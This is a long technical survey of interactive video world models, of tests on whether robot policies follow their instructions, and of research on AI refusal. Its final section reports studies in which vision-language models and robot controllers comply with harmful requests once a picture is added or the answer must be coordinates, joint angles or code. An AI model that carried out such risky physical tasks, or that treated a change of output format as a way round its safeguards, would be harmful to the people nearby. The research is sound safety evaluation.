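A video model becomes a playable world when a person can press a key, see the model generate the next fraction of a second in response, and then choose what to do next. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey, calls this closed-loop generation, whereas an ordinary video generator takes one instruction and returns a finished clip. Text can set the opening scene of a playable world, and in newer systems it can also change the scene while someone is exploring it.

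### Genie 3 and its successor

The first Genie inferred a set of possible actions from videos without recorded controls, and *WorldRoamBench* (2026) credits it with starting this line of work. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, the first version that responds in real time. It generates 720p video at 24 frames per second from a text prompt. Its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and it can recall how a place looked up to a minute earlier. Users can also type changes to the world, such as different weather or a new character, which Google DeepMind calls promptable world events.

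Parker-Holder and Fruchter list five limits:

- An agent in the world can perform only a narrow range of actions itself, even though text can cause many other changes.
- The model struggles with several independent agents interacting.
- It can't reproduce real places exactly.
- Writing in the scene is often legible only if the prompt supplied the words.
- A session lasts minutes, not hours.

Google DeepMind previewed Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on October 27, 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists sound, more natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini language models among the additions. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, but *Genie 4* reports around a minute of continuous interaction. Two minutes is double the limit only of the public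 version of Genie 3, whose sessions ended after 60 seconds according to Starling Lab (2026).

### From a key press to the next frames

The Genie 3 announcement leaves out most of the architecture, so the mechanism has to come from open systems. If $x_{<t}$ stands for the frames so far, $a$ for the user's movements and $c$ for the current prompt, such a model estimates

$$p_\theta(x_{t:t+L}\mid x_{<t},\,a_{t:t+L},\,c)$$

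This is the formula for LingBot-World in Robbyant's *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026), with the prompt added. The model samples the next $L+1$ frames, adds them to the history and repeats.

SeedLeap.ai's *Zing-0.5* (2026) describes one of the best open systems of 2026 in enough detail to follow each input. The model has five billion parameters and generates four compressed frames at a time, which decode to 16 frames of video, or two-thirds of a second. A new key press or prompt therefore has to wait for the next block. The three inputs reach the network by different routes:

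- **Movement.** Eight numbers give the strength of each key, four for moving and four for turning the view. A small encoder turns them into a vector $e_j$ for each compressed frame $j$ and adds it to the token at every position $p$ in that frame: $z_{j,p} \leftarrow z_{j,p} + e_j$.
- **Text.** The visual tokens read the prompt's vectors through cross-attention, as in a WAM.
- **Past frames.** The visual tokens also read stored keys and values from earlier frames. This store, called a *cache*, has a fixed size and holds the opening of the video, a sliding window of recent frames, and the first compressed frame after the latest change of prompt.

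When the user types a new prompt, Zing-0.5 replaces the stored text but keeps the stored frames. The scene continues from where it was, and the new prompt affects only later frames.

Zing-0.5 first generates a single image from the text and then continues it as video, because a poor first frame leads to growing errors. Google DeepMind advises Genie 3 users to split the opening prompt into one part for the world and one for the character.

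The model has to learn which changes come from the keys and which from the words. If a caption says that the camera glides forward, the model can learn to move the camera because of the caption. Robbyant therefore wrote separate kinds of caption for LingBot-World. One describes the scene without any movement, and another describes each event with its start and end times. SeedLeap.ai similarly attached captions to segments of a video, and used recordings in which the player kept steering while the described event changed.

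### What appears, what happens, what stays

A user may want to control what appears in the world, what happens there, or what must stay the same. *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures these separately, along with picture quality and physics. The benchmark has 289 cases with 1,058 turns, each a single request such as walking forward or making a helicopter appear.

| Kind of control | Example | Main measure in WBench |
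|---|---|---|
| What appears | A forest road with a river behind the viewer | A VLM checks that the described things are there, including those first out of view |
| What happens | A storm begins, or the viewer turns left | For events, five yes/no questions put to a VLM; for movement, the estimated camera path |
| What must stay the same | The trees look the same when the viewer turns back | The similarity between the first frame and the frame after a round trip |

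The five questions for each event are whether anything changed, whether the requested event occurred, whether it finished, whether the details were right, and whether the video was free of anomalies. Each "yes" is worth a point, and the benchmark rescales the average to a 100-point scale.

Ying and colleagues tested 20 models, including Genie 3 through its web interface. No model was strong on every measure. The models' ability to follow movement commands was largely independent of their other scores, and it declined the most over successive turns. *iWorld-Bench* (2026), which tested 14 models on six kinds of task, reports a trade-off between picture quality and controllability.

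Some WBench scores from September 2026, which *Zing-0.5* reproduces, show how an average can hide such differences:

| Model | Overall | What appears | Movement | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoyAI-Echo-1.5, four-step | 81.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| Zing-0.5 | 81.0 | 77.8 | 84.2 | 88.5 |
| HiDream-O1-World | 80.9 | 82.2 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| Alaya-EVOKE | 80.8 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 86.9 |

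The overall scores differ by at most 0.2 points, but the two models that best match the described setting are the worst of the four at following movements. These figures come from the 158 cases that contain only movement, because many of the models can't take text commands midway. They don't measure whether a typed event happens. *Zing-0.5* supports its claims about text events with selected recordings, such as a sled rider who opens an umbrella on request, and gives no success rate.

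### When the old frames outweigh the new prompt

The best measurements for typed changes come from Park, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts, each describing a scene before and after a change, for example in colour or motion. Each video ran for ten seconds, with the new prompt arriving halfway, and a vision-language model judged whether the change appeared.

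| Model | Within about 1.5 seconds | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| LongLive | 25% | 11% | 64% |

Both models build on a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, so larger systems such as Genie 4 may do much better. But the reason for the failures applies to any model that generates new frames from its own earlier ones.

*LongLive* (2025) blamed traces of the old prompt in the cache. Its remedy is to recompute the stored keys and values under the new prompt. *Infinity-RoPE* (2025) found that this did not fully erase the old prompt, and instead discards most of the cache. Park and colleagues tested whether the old words were really the problem. They ran a model up to the change of prompt, fixed the random noise for the next block, and measured how far the new prompt moved the model's prediction $\hat{x}$:

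$$\rho(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat{x}(C, y_{\text{new}}) - \hat{x}(C, y_{\text{old}})\rVert}{\lVert \hat{x}(\varnothing, y_{\text{new}}) - \hat{x}(\varnothing, y_{\text{old}})\rVert}$$

Here $C$ is the cache and $\varnothing$ is an empty one. A $\rho$ of 1 would mean that the cached frames do not weaken the prompt. At the first denoising step, $\rho$ was 0.18 for Self Forcing and 0.27 for LongLive, even though LongLive had already recomputed its cache. With only the most recent block in the cache, the values rose only to 0.28 and 0.42. Most of the resistance must therefore come from what the frames show. Park and colleagues call this resistance *context inertia*.

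In one example, the prompt was changed from a white bear to a black one. The bear stayed white with the full cache, because the memory that keeps the world the same also prevents the requested change. Emptying the cache produced a black bear, but it was a different bear in a different place.

Bayes' rule puts the conflict in one line. For the next block $s$, given its noisy version $x$,

$$p(s\mid x, C, y_{\text{new}}) \;\propto\; p(s\mid x, C)\;p(y_{\text{new}}\mid s, C)$$

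The first factor favours a natural continuation of the remembered frames, and the second favours the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frames favour an empty road over a road with a deer by 99 to 1, and the prompt favours the deer by 20 to 1. The combined odds of a deer are then 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

The first factor also includes what the model has learned about physics. Real footage almost never shows a deer appearing from nowhere on a clear road, so that should be harder to prompt than a deer stepping out from the trees. A prompt can conflict with the frames, the physics or both, and $\rho$ does not separate the two kinds of conflict. Even when the prompt overrides them, the result may not be plausible. Ying and colleagues found that physical correctness correlated with picture quality but not with control.

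Park and colleagues' remedy, *residual guidance*, measures the prompt's effect without the cache and applies it to a prediction made with the cache. It adds noise to the previous block $s_{k-1}$, giving $\tilde{x}_{k-1}$, has the model redraw it under the new prompt from an empty cache, and takes the difference:

$$r_k = \hat{x}(\tilde{x}_{k-1}\mid \varnothing, y_{\text{new}}) - s_{k-1}$$

It then adds $r_k$ to the next block at full strength in the first of four denoising steps and at half strength in the second. These early steps matter most because the first largely settles the block's content. Classifier-free guidance helps much less here because it compares two predictions that both use the cache.

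| Test, averaged over seven models | Without residual guidance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute changes in a 5-second video | 21% | 58% |
| Three events in 10 seconds | 47% | 66% |
| Six prompts in 60 seconds | 66% | 81% |

The method needs no training and slowed generation by only 6% in the first test. However, part of the correction pushes the output away from the old picture regardless of what the new prompt asks for, so it could also change things that should stay the same.

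Zing-0.5 keeps its old frames when the prompt changes, which exposes it to the same inertia. Its training may reduce the problem. The version that generates short blocks learned from a teacher model that processes a whole event at once, and both were trained on videos in which the prompt changes partway through. Without a success rate for typed events, it is hard to tell how much this helped.

A language model, Gemini, plans for the Genie 4 world model. It breaks a goal into steps, checks the incoming frames to verify that each step succeeded, and changes the plan if the user intervenes, according to the announcement quoted in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026). This resembles a planner above robot skills, with a world model in place of the robot. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and passes each step to Genie 4 as a text caption, which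 a person could read. Checking the steps should catch an event that never happens, but an event can succeed and still damage the rest of the scene. Google DeepMind acknowledges that details and objects can drift, more noticeably "after multiple complex prompt edits".

### A deer crosses the road

Suppose someone is driving along a forest road in a generated world and types "a deer crosses the road". The prompt doesn't specify the deer's size, which side it comes from, how far ahead it appears, whether it walks or bolts, where it goes afterwards, or whether an oncoming car brakes. The model fills in these details from the current frames and from the deer in its training videos. Google demonstrated something similar with Genie 3, adding a herd of deer to a ski slope. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that the deer didn't move in the most realistic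 way.

The prompt also doesn't list everything that should stay the same, such as the weather, the road signs and the user's speed. If forest deer in the training videos mostly appear at dusk, the sky may darken when the user asks for a deer. The WBench questions would catch this only if the VLM counted it as an anomaly, and the score would then drop by one point in five, to 80. A deer that crossed properly in an unchanged scene but had the wrong antlers would get the same score. The VLM could also miss a vanished road sign because such scenes usually have one, much as VLMs report the usual number of legs on an altered dog.

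A paired test would be more sensitive. Researchers could generate the drive twice from the same random seed and with the same key presses, and type the deer prompt in only one run. Park and colleagues used shared seeds in this way to make the frames before a change identical. Any later difference then comes from the prompt, and several comparisons can sort the wanted differences from the rest:

| Possible side effect | How to detect it |
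|---|---|
| The light, trees or signs change | Compare the parts of the picture that the deer and its shadow never touch |
| The view swings towards the deer | Estimate the camera's path in both runs |
| An oncoming car disappears | Track each object that was visible before the prompt |
| The road behind the driver changes | Turn round in both runs and compare what is there |

The camera check matters because, as *Zing-0.5* points out, a change of prompt can shift the viewpoint even when the keys haven't changed.

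Some differences would follow from any change of wording, so the test needs a third run in which the user types only a rephrased description of the empty road. If $D$ is the average difference outside the deer's area, the side effect of the deer itself is

$$S = D(\text{deer}, \text{original}) - D(\text{rephrased}, \text{original})$$

With hypothetical values of 0.12 and 0.09, only 0.03 of the change would be due to the deer. A person would still have to decide which effects are legitimate, since an oncoming car could reasonably brake but not vanish.

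The deer's later location is harder to control. *Zing-0.5* notes that its model keeps no separate record of objects, so once an animal leaves the picture, only the stored frames contain information about it. After a change of prompt, the cache preserves the first frame, which covers a fraction of a second and may show the road before the deer stepped out. If the driver turns back a minute later, the model may have no record of the animal or of anything it knocked over.

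Such errors matter most when somebody uses the world to train or test another system. Waymo (2026) built its driving simulator on Genie 3. If every generated deer appeared under a darker sky, driving software trained on these scenes could learn to associate deer with dusk. Parker-Holder told Engadget that Genie shouldn't be an agent's only training environment, but that it can reveal unsafe behaviour even when the settings it generates are imperfect.

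### Where content safeguards sit

A developer can try to prevent harmful scenes by removing material from the training data, checking prompts, or checking frames before the user sees them. Interaction makes the last two methods harder than they are for an ordinary video generator. "He falls asleep" is a harmless prompt if the man is on a sofa but a dangerous one if he is driving, so a prompt filter needs information about the current scene. It also can't detect harm caused by key presses, such as when the user steers into a deer. An output filter can detect both kinds of harm, but it has to classify each block of frames within a fraction of a second or delay the video.

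Developers have disclosed little about which of these they use. For Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter mention work with an internal responsibility team and early access for a small group of academics and creators, but no particular filter. For Genie 4, Google DeepMind cites "strict safety guardrails" consistent with its policies for other models, internal safety evaluations before launch, and a first release to trusted testers. It doesn't say whether the guardrails act on prompts, frames or training data. Gemini already interprets prompts for Genie 4, so that step would be a natural place to refuse them, but Google DeepMind hasn't said that this happens.

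All of Genie 4's video and audio carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that helps identify AI-generated material. In February 2026, Starling Lab criticised Genie 3 and similar tools for attaching no provenance metadata, a record in the file of how it was made. Watermarks and metadata help viewers recognise a generated scene, but do not prevent anyone from generating one.

The companies behind the open systems disclose more about their data, though mainly about its quality. SeedLeap.ai removed duplicates and clips that were blurred, badly exposed or full of text. Robbyant filtered by resolution, length, visual quality and amount of motion. Neither company lists a filter for violent or sexual content. Both released their models' weights, so anyone who runs a copy can leave out a prompt or output filter. Of the three kinds of safeguard, only the choice of training data would still affect the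 copy, and further training could undo that too.

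## Does the instruction change what the robot does?

If a kitchen robot puts the mug in the sink every time someone asks, it may be following the instruction, or it may have learned to put the mug in the sink whenever it sees that counter, whatever anyone says. Ordinary success rates can't distinguish these explanations, because most benchmarks test each scene with the same instruction the policy learned there.

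### Why ignoring the words can cost nothing

When a policy learns by imitation, its loss falls as it gives the demonstrated movement a higher probability. The instruction can lower this loss only by revealing something about the movement that the scene does not. Information theory calls this quantity *conditional mutual information*:

$$I(A;L\mid V) = H(A\mid V) - H(A\mid V,L)$$

Here $V$ is the camera's view at the start, $L$ is the instruction, $A$ is the demonstrated movement and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If every recording from one counter shows the mug going into the sink, the instruction adds no information about the movement. The two terms on the right are then equal, and a policy that ignores the words has the same loss as one that uses them.

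Suppose instead that half the recordings from that counter show the arm moving the mug and half show it moving the bowl, each with a matching instruction. A policy that ignores the instruction can do no better than give each movement a probability of ½, for a loss of $-\log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit, while one that uses it can give the right movement a probability of 1, for a loss of 0. If 95% of the recordings showed the arm moving the mug, ignoring the instruction would add only 0.29 bits to the loss on average.

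Even when the instruction provides a full bit of information, it is a weak training signal, because the camera image shows which task is under way once the arm has moved partway towards the mug. The instruction therefore adds information only early in each recording. Rewording it doesn't help, because ten ways of asking for the mug give no more information about the movement than one. Policies trained by flow matching minimise squared error rather than a loss measured in bits, but they also gain nothing from words that add no information.

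In *LangForce* (2026), a VLA trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary version. Real training data may also do little to make instructions necessary. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA datasets were linguistically unique. *Language2Drive* (2026) similarly proposes that driving models may learn a single expert route for each scene, but adds that only controlled training comparisons can establish how much they rely on the scene.

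Fine-tuning also seems to reorganise a policy's internal vectors around scenes. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5's middle-layer vectors for the same instructions clustered by the named object before fine-tuning and by the scene afterwards, although a probe could still identify the object.

### Changing the words and keeping the scene

Researchers can test a policy by changing only the instruction. The result depends on what they change it to:

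| New instruction | A policy that follows words | A policy that ignores words |
|---|---|---|
| The same task in other words | Does the usual task | Does the usual task |
| No instruction, or nonsense | Has no task to do | Does the usual task |
| A different task that is possible in the scene | Does the new task | Does the usual task |

Rewording the instruction is the most common test and the least informative. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways to produce 10,030 variants. *Libra-VLA* (2026) explains that the language variants use synonyms or a new sentence structure without changing the meaning, for example "grasp" in place of "pick up". *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one VLA completed 83.9% of 1,537 such variants without extra training, compared with 96.8% of the standard trials.

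LIBERO-Para concentrates on language, with 4,092 reworded instructions. Of these, 870 change the words for the action, 259 change the words for the object and 2,963 change both, according to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The paper trained its policies for this test on LIBERO's Goal tasks, ten tasks that share a scene. A policy that ignored the instruction could do little better than guess among the ten, and would succeed about 10% of the time.

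In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), policies scored between 51.2% and 82.2% on LIBERO-Para, a much wider spread than on unaltered tasks. The policy with the best average on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly tests changes other than wording, ranked only fourth on LIBERO-Para. Robustness to a moved camera or new lighting is therefore a poor guide to robustness to new phrasing.

Typing errors can affect a policy's success more than paraphrasing does. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), GR00T N1.7 succeeded 61 to 62% of the time at all three levels of paraphrasing, but its success fell from 61.0 to 42.5% as typing errors became more severe. The policy was therefore responding to the text, even though stronger paraphrasing barely affected its success.

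Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence shows how well a model can infer the task from the scene. Jiang and colleagues did this for two VLAs and two WAMs and counted how often each still completed the original task. Each scene in LIBERO's Object tasks has its own usual target, whereas in the Goal tasks the scene alone doesn't identify the task.

| Policy | Object tasks, original → random sentence | Goal tasks, original → random sentence |
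|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | 98.2 → 64.9% | 98.0 → 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 (VLA) | 98.5 → 52.8% | 97.5 → 4.0% |
| FastWAM (WAM) | 100.0 → 87.0% | 97.0 → 4.8% |
| LingBot-VA (WAM) | 99.6 → 49.2% | 97.2 → 12.0% |

On the Goal tasks, the policies did about as well as guessing, or worse, but they still completed about half to seven-eighths of the attempts on the Object tasks. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a larger contrast. With a generic command such as "do something", a version of π0 succeeded on 96.2% of the Object tasks and 5.4% of the Goal tasks.

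The drop on the Object tasks doesn't mean the policies understood the original sentences. When Jiang and colleagues kept the sentence but replaced its nouns with random ones, the four policies still completed 83 to 97% of these tasks. An unfamiliar sentence can apparently disrupt even a policy that makes little use of the object's name.

The most direct test is to ask the robot for something else it could do. As described earlier, Jiang and colleagues' policies nearly always went for the old object in simulation. On real robots, π0.5 completed the task with the old object 74.2% of the time and with the requested one 5.8% of the time. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports the same pattern on its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, where every policy did poorly on the new instructions and instead performed tasks it had learned well.

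*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reported that policies' outputs did not change even when the instruction was garbled, but the collapse on the Goal tasks shows that this does not always hold.

*InstructMove* (2026) found π0.5 more responsive to instructions. In 100 fixed scenes with unfamiliar objects, the policy could find a new target when the instruction described one. The difference may come from training data, since InstructMove builds scenes where several actions are possible and only the instruction determines the right one. But π0.5 still often grasped something when the instruction had no valid target. *VLA-RISK* includes instructions that no robot could carry out, such as picking up a "red blue cup" or moving a drawer upward, so a policy that always produces some movement can't pass its test.

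### Two studies of what happens inside

Two studies that looked inside VLAs seem to disagree about whether language matters. In the ICLR 2026 abstract of the first, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang reported that π0.5's internal activations distinguished different prompts with 99.3% accuracy, yet the policy did as well with an empty prompt as with the right one. They concluded that the language pathway was "read but not used".

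The current version of the paper has very different results for π0.5:

| LIBERO tasks | Earlier version, right → empty prompt | Current version, right → empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 77.4 → 77.0% | 91.0 → 31.6% |
| Goal | 83.3 → 80.0% | 92.6 → 5.8% |

The current figures deserve more weight because they come from 500 episodes per condition. The earlier version was also inconsistent, since another of its tables listed 0% for π0.5 on the Goal tasks without a prompt. Grant and colleagues now conclude that policies encode the prompt but use it only when the scene doesn't determine the goal. OpenVLA-OFT's results fit this well, since with an empty prompt its success fell only from 100 to 96% on the Object tasks, but from 98 to 12% on the Goal tasks. But the success of SmolVLA, a smaller policy, fell from 89.2% to 0 on the Object tasks, so a policy can depend on the prompt even when the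 scene determines the goal.

The 99.3% figure is little evidence of understanding, because the probe had to identify only the category of prompt, such as empty or negated, which is much easier than working out what the robot should do. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Changing the object's name also did not detectably change where the gripper ended up.

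They also tested whether the language signal could select a goal. They replaced the instruction with filler words, then added a single direction to the activations in an early layer of π0.5's language model. The direction came from the difference between the activations for the true instruction and those for the filler. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 when they added a random direction and 139 with the true instruction. The later layers must therefore use this signal. However, because the filler gave no goal, the experiment did not test whether the signal could override a competing instruction.

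The October 2026 study, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured something else. It took 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's long tasks and altered the instruction in five ways: with synonyms, with more general words, with reversed directions, with the names of absent objects, or by deleting it. It then traced the effect through the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 by *activation patching*. For each layer $\ell$, this method runs the model on the altered instruction, inserts that layer's activations from the original run, and measures the change in error:

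$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{original}}\big) - M\big(a_\ell^{\text{altered}}\big)$$

$M$ is the error between the predicted movement and the recorded one. A large effect means the layer carries information that influences the movement.

Both policies reacted strongly to an empty instruction and especially to reversed directions, such as "right plate" for "left plate". They reacted weakly to instructions that named an object not in the scene. In GR00T N1.7, this had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

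These results are more reliable for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5. The study used a faster approximation for most measurements and checked selected layers with exact patching. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). Both found a strong reaction to reversed directions in π0.5, but the effects they measured had opposite signs.

Much of the apparent conflict with Grant and colleagues disappears with their revised figures. Both studies now find that deleting the instruction matters, and both find little response to the object's name. Three differences between the studies can explain much of the rest:

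- **Models.** Only π0.5 is in both studies. Grant and colleagues also tested GR00T N1.5, an older model than GR00T N1.7.
- **Tasks.** The October study used only long tasks, some of which require the robot to tell a left plate from a right one. On LIBERO's long tasks, Grant and colleagues found that π0.5's success fell from 86.4 to 56.6% without a prompt.
- **Metrics.** Grant and colleagues counted completed tasks, while the October study measured changes in single predictions. A robot can start along a slightly different path, correct itself from the next camera image and still succeed.

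A policy can also react strongly to a changed instruction but do the wrong thing. If "left plate" becomes "right plate", a policy that correctly switches plates moves away from the original recording, and so does one that responds incorrectly. The October study would count both as errors. *LA4VLA* (2026) suggests a way to separate them, using short commands such as moving an object to the left, where the correct direction is easy to measure. It keeps the command the same but removes or swaps the image. If the movement changes direction with the image, the policy is probably relying on the image instead of the command.

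### Dishes in the trash

π0.7, whose prompt can include generated pictures as well as text, has passed some of the harder tests of this kind. Ai and colleagues first gave it 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each scenario had three to six instructions, such as tidying objects or cleaning up a spill, and the rooms were messy enough to allow many other tasks. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or its successor, π0.6.

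They then compared ordinary requests with unusual ones. All the models could handle requests like "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did better than the others when the request described an object indirectly, for example as the object a person would use to eat soup or the fruit on the largest plate. Adding generated subgoal images improved its results further.

In two other tests, Ai and colleagues asked robots to do the reverse of what the training data showed. In the recordings, robots that cleared tables always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. The first test asked for dishes in the trash bin and trash in the dish bin. The second was the microwave-to-fridge task described earlier. The earlier models struggled with both requests, and π0.7 did significantly better.

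This is good evidence that the words affected π0.7's behaviour, because a policy that had only learned the habit would have done the opposite of what was asked. How reliably π0.7 followed the words is less clear, because the tests measured progress through the task, which may include credit for steps that both versions share, such as picking up a plate.

The argument about bits suggests why the subgoal images were critical for the fridge task. The sentence "put the food in the fridge" may add little to what the policy can already predict from a familiar scene. A picture of the near future rules out most other movements, so using it helps the policy a lot during training. The image generator was also trained on a broad range of web images before it was trained on robot recordings, so it can draw food in a fridge even though the robot data contain no such task.

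The image generator still has to interpret the instruction. If it drew the food going back into the microwave, the policy would probably follow the picture. The experiment also can't separate all the causes of π0.7's improvement, because π0.7 differs from π0.5 in data, memory and size as well as prompts.

### Making the words matter

Developers can make a policy respond more to instructions by changing the training data, the prompt or the way the policy runs:

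| Remedy | What it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Several tasks per scene | New demonstrations | The policy may still fail on combinations nobody recorded |
| Relabelled data | A program or model that produces new instructions and matching movements | The new movements must be physically correct |
| Richer prompts | Labels for existing recordings, and sometimes an image generator | The policy may use the labels or images more than the words |
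| Stronger text guidance | An extra prediction without the instruction | It can only amplify an effect that the words already have |

Recording several tasks per scene addresses the cause most directly, because the same picture is then paired with different movements. The tasks should be about equally common, because if the robot still uses the mug in nearly all the recordings from a counter, always choosing the mug adds little to the policy's training error. The arm also has to start from similar positions in the extra recordings, or the policy could identify the task from where the arm starts.

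Relabelling takes less work because it reuses old scenes. *Language2Drive* describes how SimLingo, a driving model, learned from alternative instructions and actions for the same view of the road. Jiang and colleagues mention a similar method, CAST, for mobile robots. The action has to change along with the instruction, since labelling a recording of a robot picking up the mug "pick up the bowl" would teach the wrong movement. A program can calculate an alternative path for a car fairly easily, but a new grasp involves contact and friction, so the method is probably harder to apply to robot arms.

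Richer prompts similarly help by giving the policy information that the overall instruction lacks. In a long cleaning task, for example, the same kitchen appears with many different next steps, and a label identifies the current one. But a policy can learn to respond to a label such as "quality: 5" without learning to tell "mug" from "bowl", so developers still have to test separately whether it distinguishes object words.

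Guidance can strengthen the effect of the instruction without changing the trained VLA. *When Vision Overrides Language* proposes Counterfactual Action Guidance, which combines the VLA's movements with those of a policy that receives no instruction. The paper reports consistent improvements on LIBERO-CF and on real robots. Ji and colleagues succeeded in amplifying the instruction signal inside a WAM, which also suggests that some policies contain a usable signal that is too weak on its own.

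Guidance helps less when the two predictions differ only because a sentence is familiar or strange. Amplifying that difference would change the movement without bringing the gripper closer to the mug. A policy can also depend too much on words. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes instruction shortcuts that override visual grounding. For example, a familiar sentence might trigger a memorised reach even after someone has moved the mug.

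Grant and colleagues found movements of this kind inside π0.5 on a real arm. They moved one task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, then copied activations from that task into the action expert during another task. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position. Without the copied activations, it went to the new position, so the policy normally uses vision to correct its path. A test of stronger guidance should therefore change the objects' positions as well as the instruction, to check that the policy still uses both.

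## Do refusal and knowledge of harm carry over to action?

A chat model declines a request by writing a sentence such as "I can't help with that". Many VLAs output only movements, so the closest they can come to refusing is to keep the arm still. A policy won't necessarily do this for requests its language backbone would have declined. Ordinary robot recordings don't teach it to, because nearly all of them show a robot following instructions.

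A robot's failure to complete a harmful task is also hard to interpret. If it doesn't pour bleach into vinegar, it may have stopped because of the danger, or it may have missed the bottle. This complicates any test of *semantic safety*, which means avoiding actions that are harmful because of the objects, people or purposes involved, even when the movement is ordinary.

### A blank picture can weaken refusal

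Refusal can weaken as soon as developers add image input to a language model. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, asked three open models 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need to answer it. The table shows how often the models gave an unsafe answer.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
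|---|---|---|---|
| Question with its picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Question with a blank picture | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Question with a caption instead of the picture | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Question alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

A blank picture did about as much damage as a real one, so the content of the pictures can't be the main cause. Liu and colleagues propose that any picture moves the model's internal vectors away from the region where the language model learned to refuse. To test this, they estimated the shift and reversed it:

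$$h^* = h_{\text{picture}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

Here $h_{\text{picture}}$ is the vector for the question with its picture, $h_{\text{text}}$ the vector for the question alone, and $h_{\text{blank}}$ the vector for the question with a meaningless picture. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much of the shift to reverse. This correction reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.15% and lowered its scores on two tests of general ability by about two points each. The correction involved no retraining, so the model's ability to refuse was apparently still in its weights but went unused when a picture was present.

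The effect varies with the questions. On a second set, of prompts that people wrote to get around safety training, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 21.5% of the time with a picture and 12.7% without one. These are older models, and some newer ones reliably refuse harmful questions that come with a picture. But those newer models refuse far less reliably when the request calls for something other than a sentence.

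### The same request, answered with a point or a movement

Many vision-language models can return a point or a box on an image, which can give a robot the position it needs to pick something up. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair differ only in whether the model is to answer in words or by marking the relevant person, object or place on the image.

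All five models tested refused less often when asked for a location than when asked to answer in words. On requests for direct harm, the average refusal rate was 62.9% in words and 19.4% for a point or box. On requests that relied on social stereotypes, it fell from 75.9% to 16.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rates on direct harm, at 93.6% in words and 74.1% for a point or box. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype requests, that reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but the model marked a target in more than 99% of cases.

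Models might refuse less often when asked for a box because the format leaves no obvious room for a refusal. Shayegani and colleagues therefore told four of the models that they could refuse by returning placeholder coordinates. Refusals rose in most cases, but even with this way to refuse, every model still refused less often than it did in words. A plain instruction to refuse dangerous requests also helped, and it accounted for most of the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

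A training experiment shows more directly that refusals learned in words may not transfer. After training only on text refusals, Qwen3-VL-8B refused more of the direct-harm questions in words (86.5%, up from 78.0%) but fewer of the requests for a location (1.8%, down from 9.7%). The training mixture probably still contained ordinary location examples, which all end in a box, and these could explain why the refusal rate for location requests fell instead of staying level.

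Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to a two-armed robot in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. They gave seven leading models five risky tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in water, and varied only what the models had to produce.

| What the model had to produce | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
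| A written plan, as the robot's controller | 84% |
| A program for the robot | 25% |
| Gripper positions, from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper positions, with a list of the objects as well | 18% |
| Joint angles, from camera images | 19% |

These figures come from simulation. On the physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper positions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none of its trials on the robot.

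Unlike a VLA, these models can write sentences while they control the arm, so they could have refused in words. They also refused most often when they wrote a plan as the robot's controller, so being told about the robot did not make them comply. Visual errors explain part of the drop, because some models mistook a doll for a bag. But the object list should have prevented these errors, and it did not change the overall rate.

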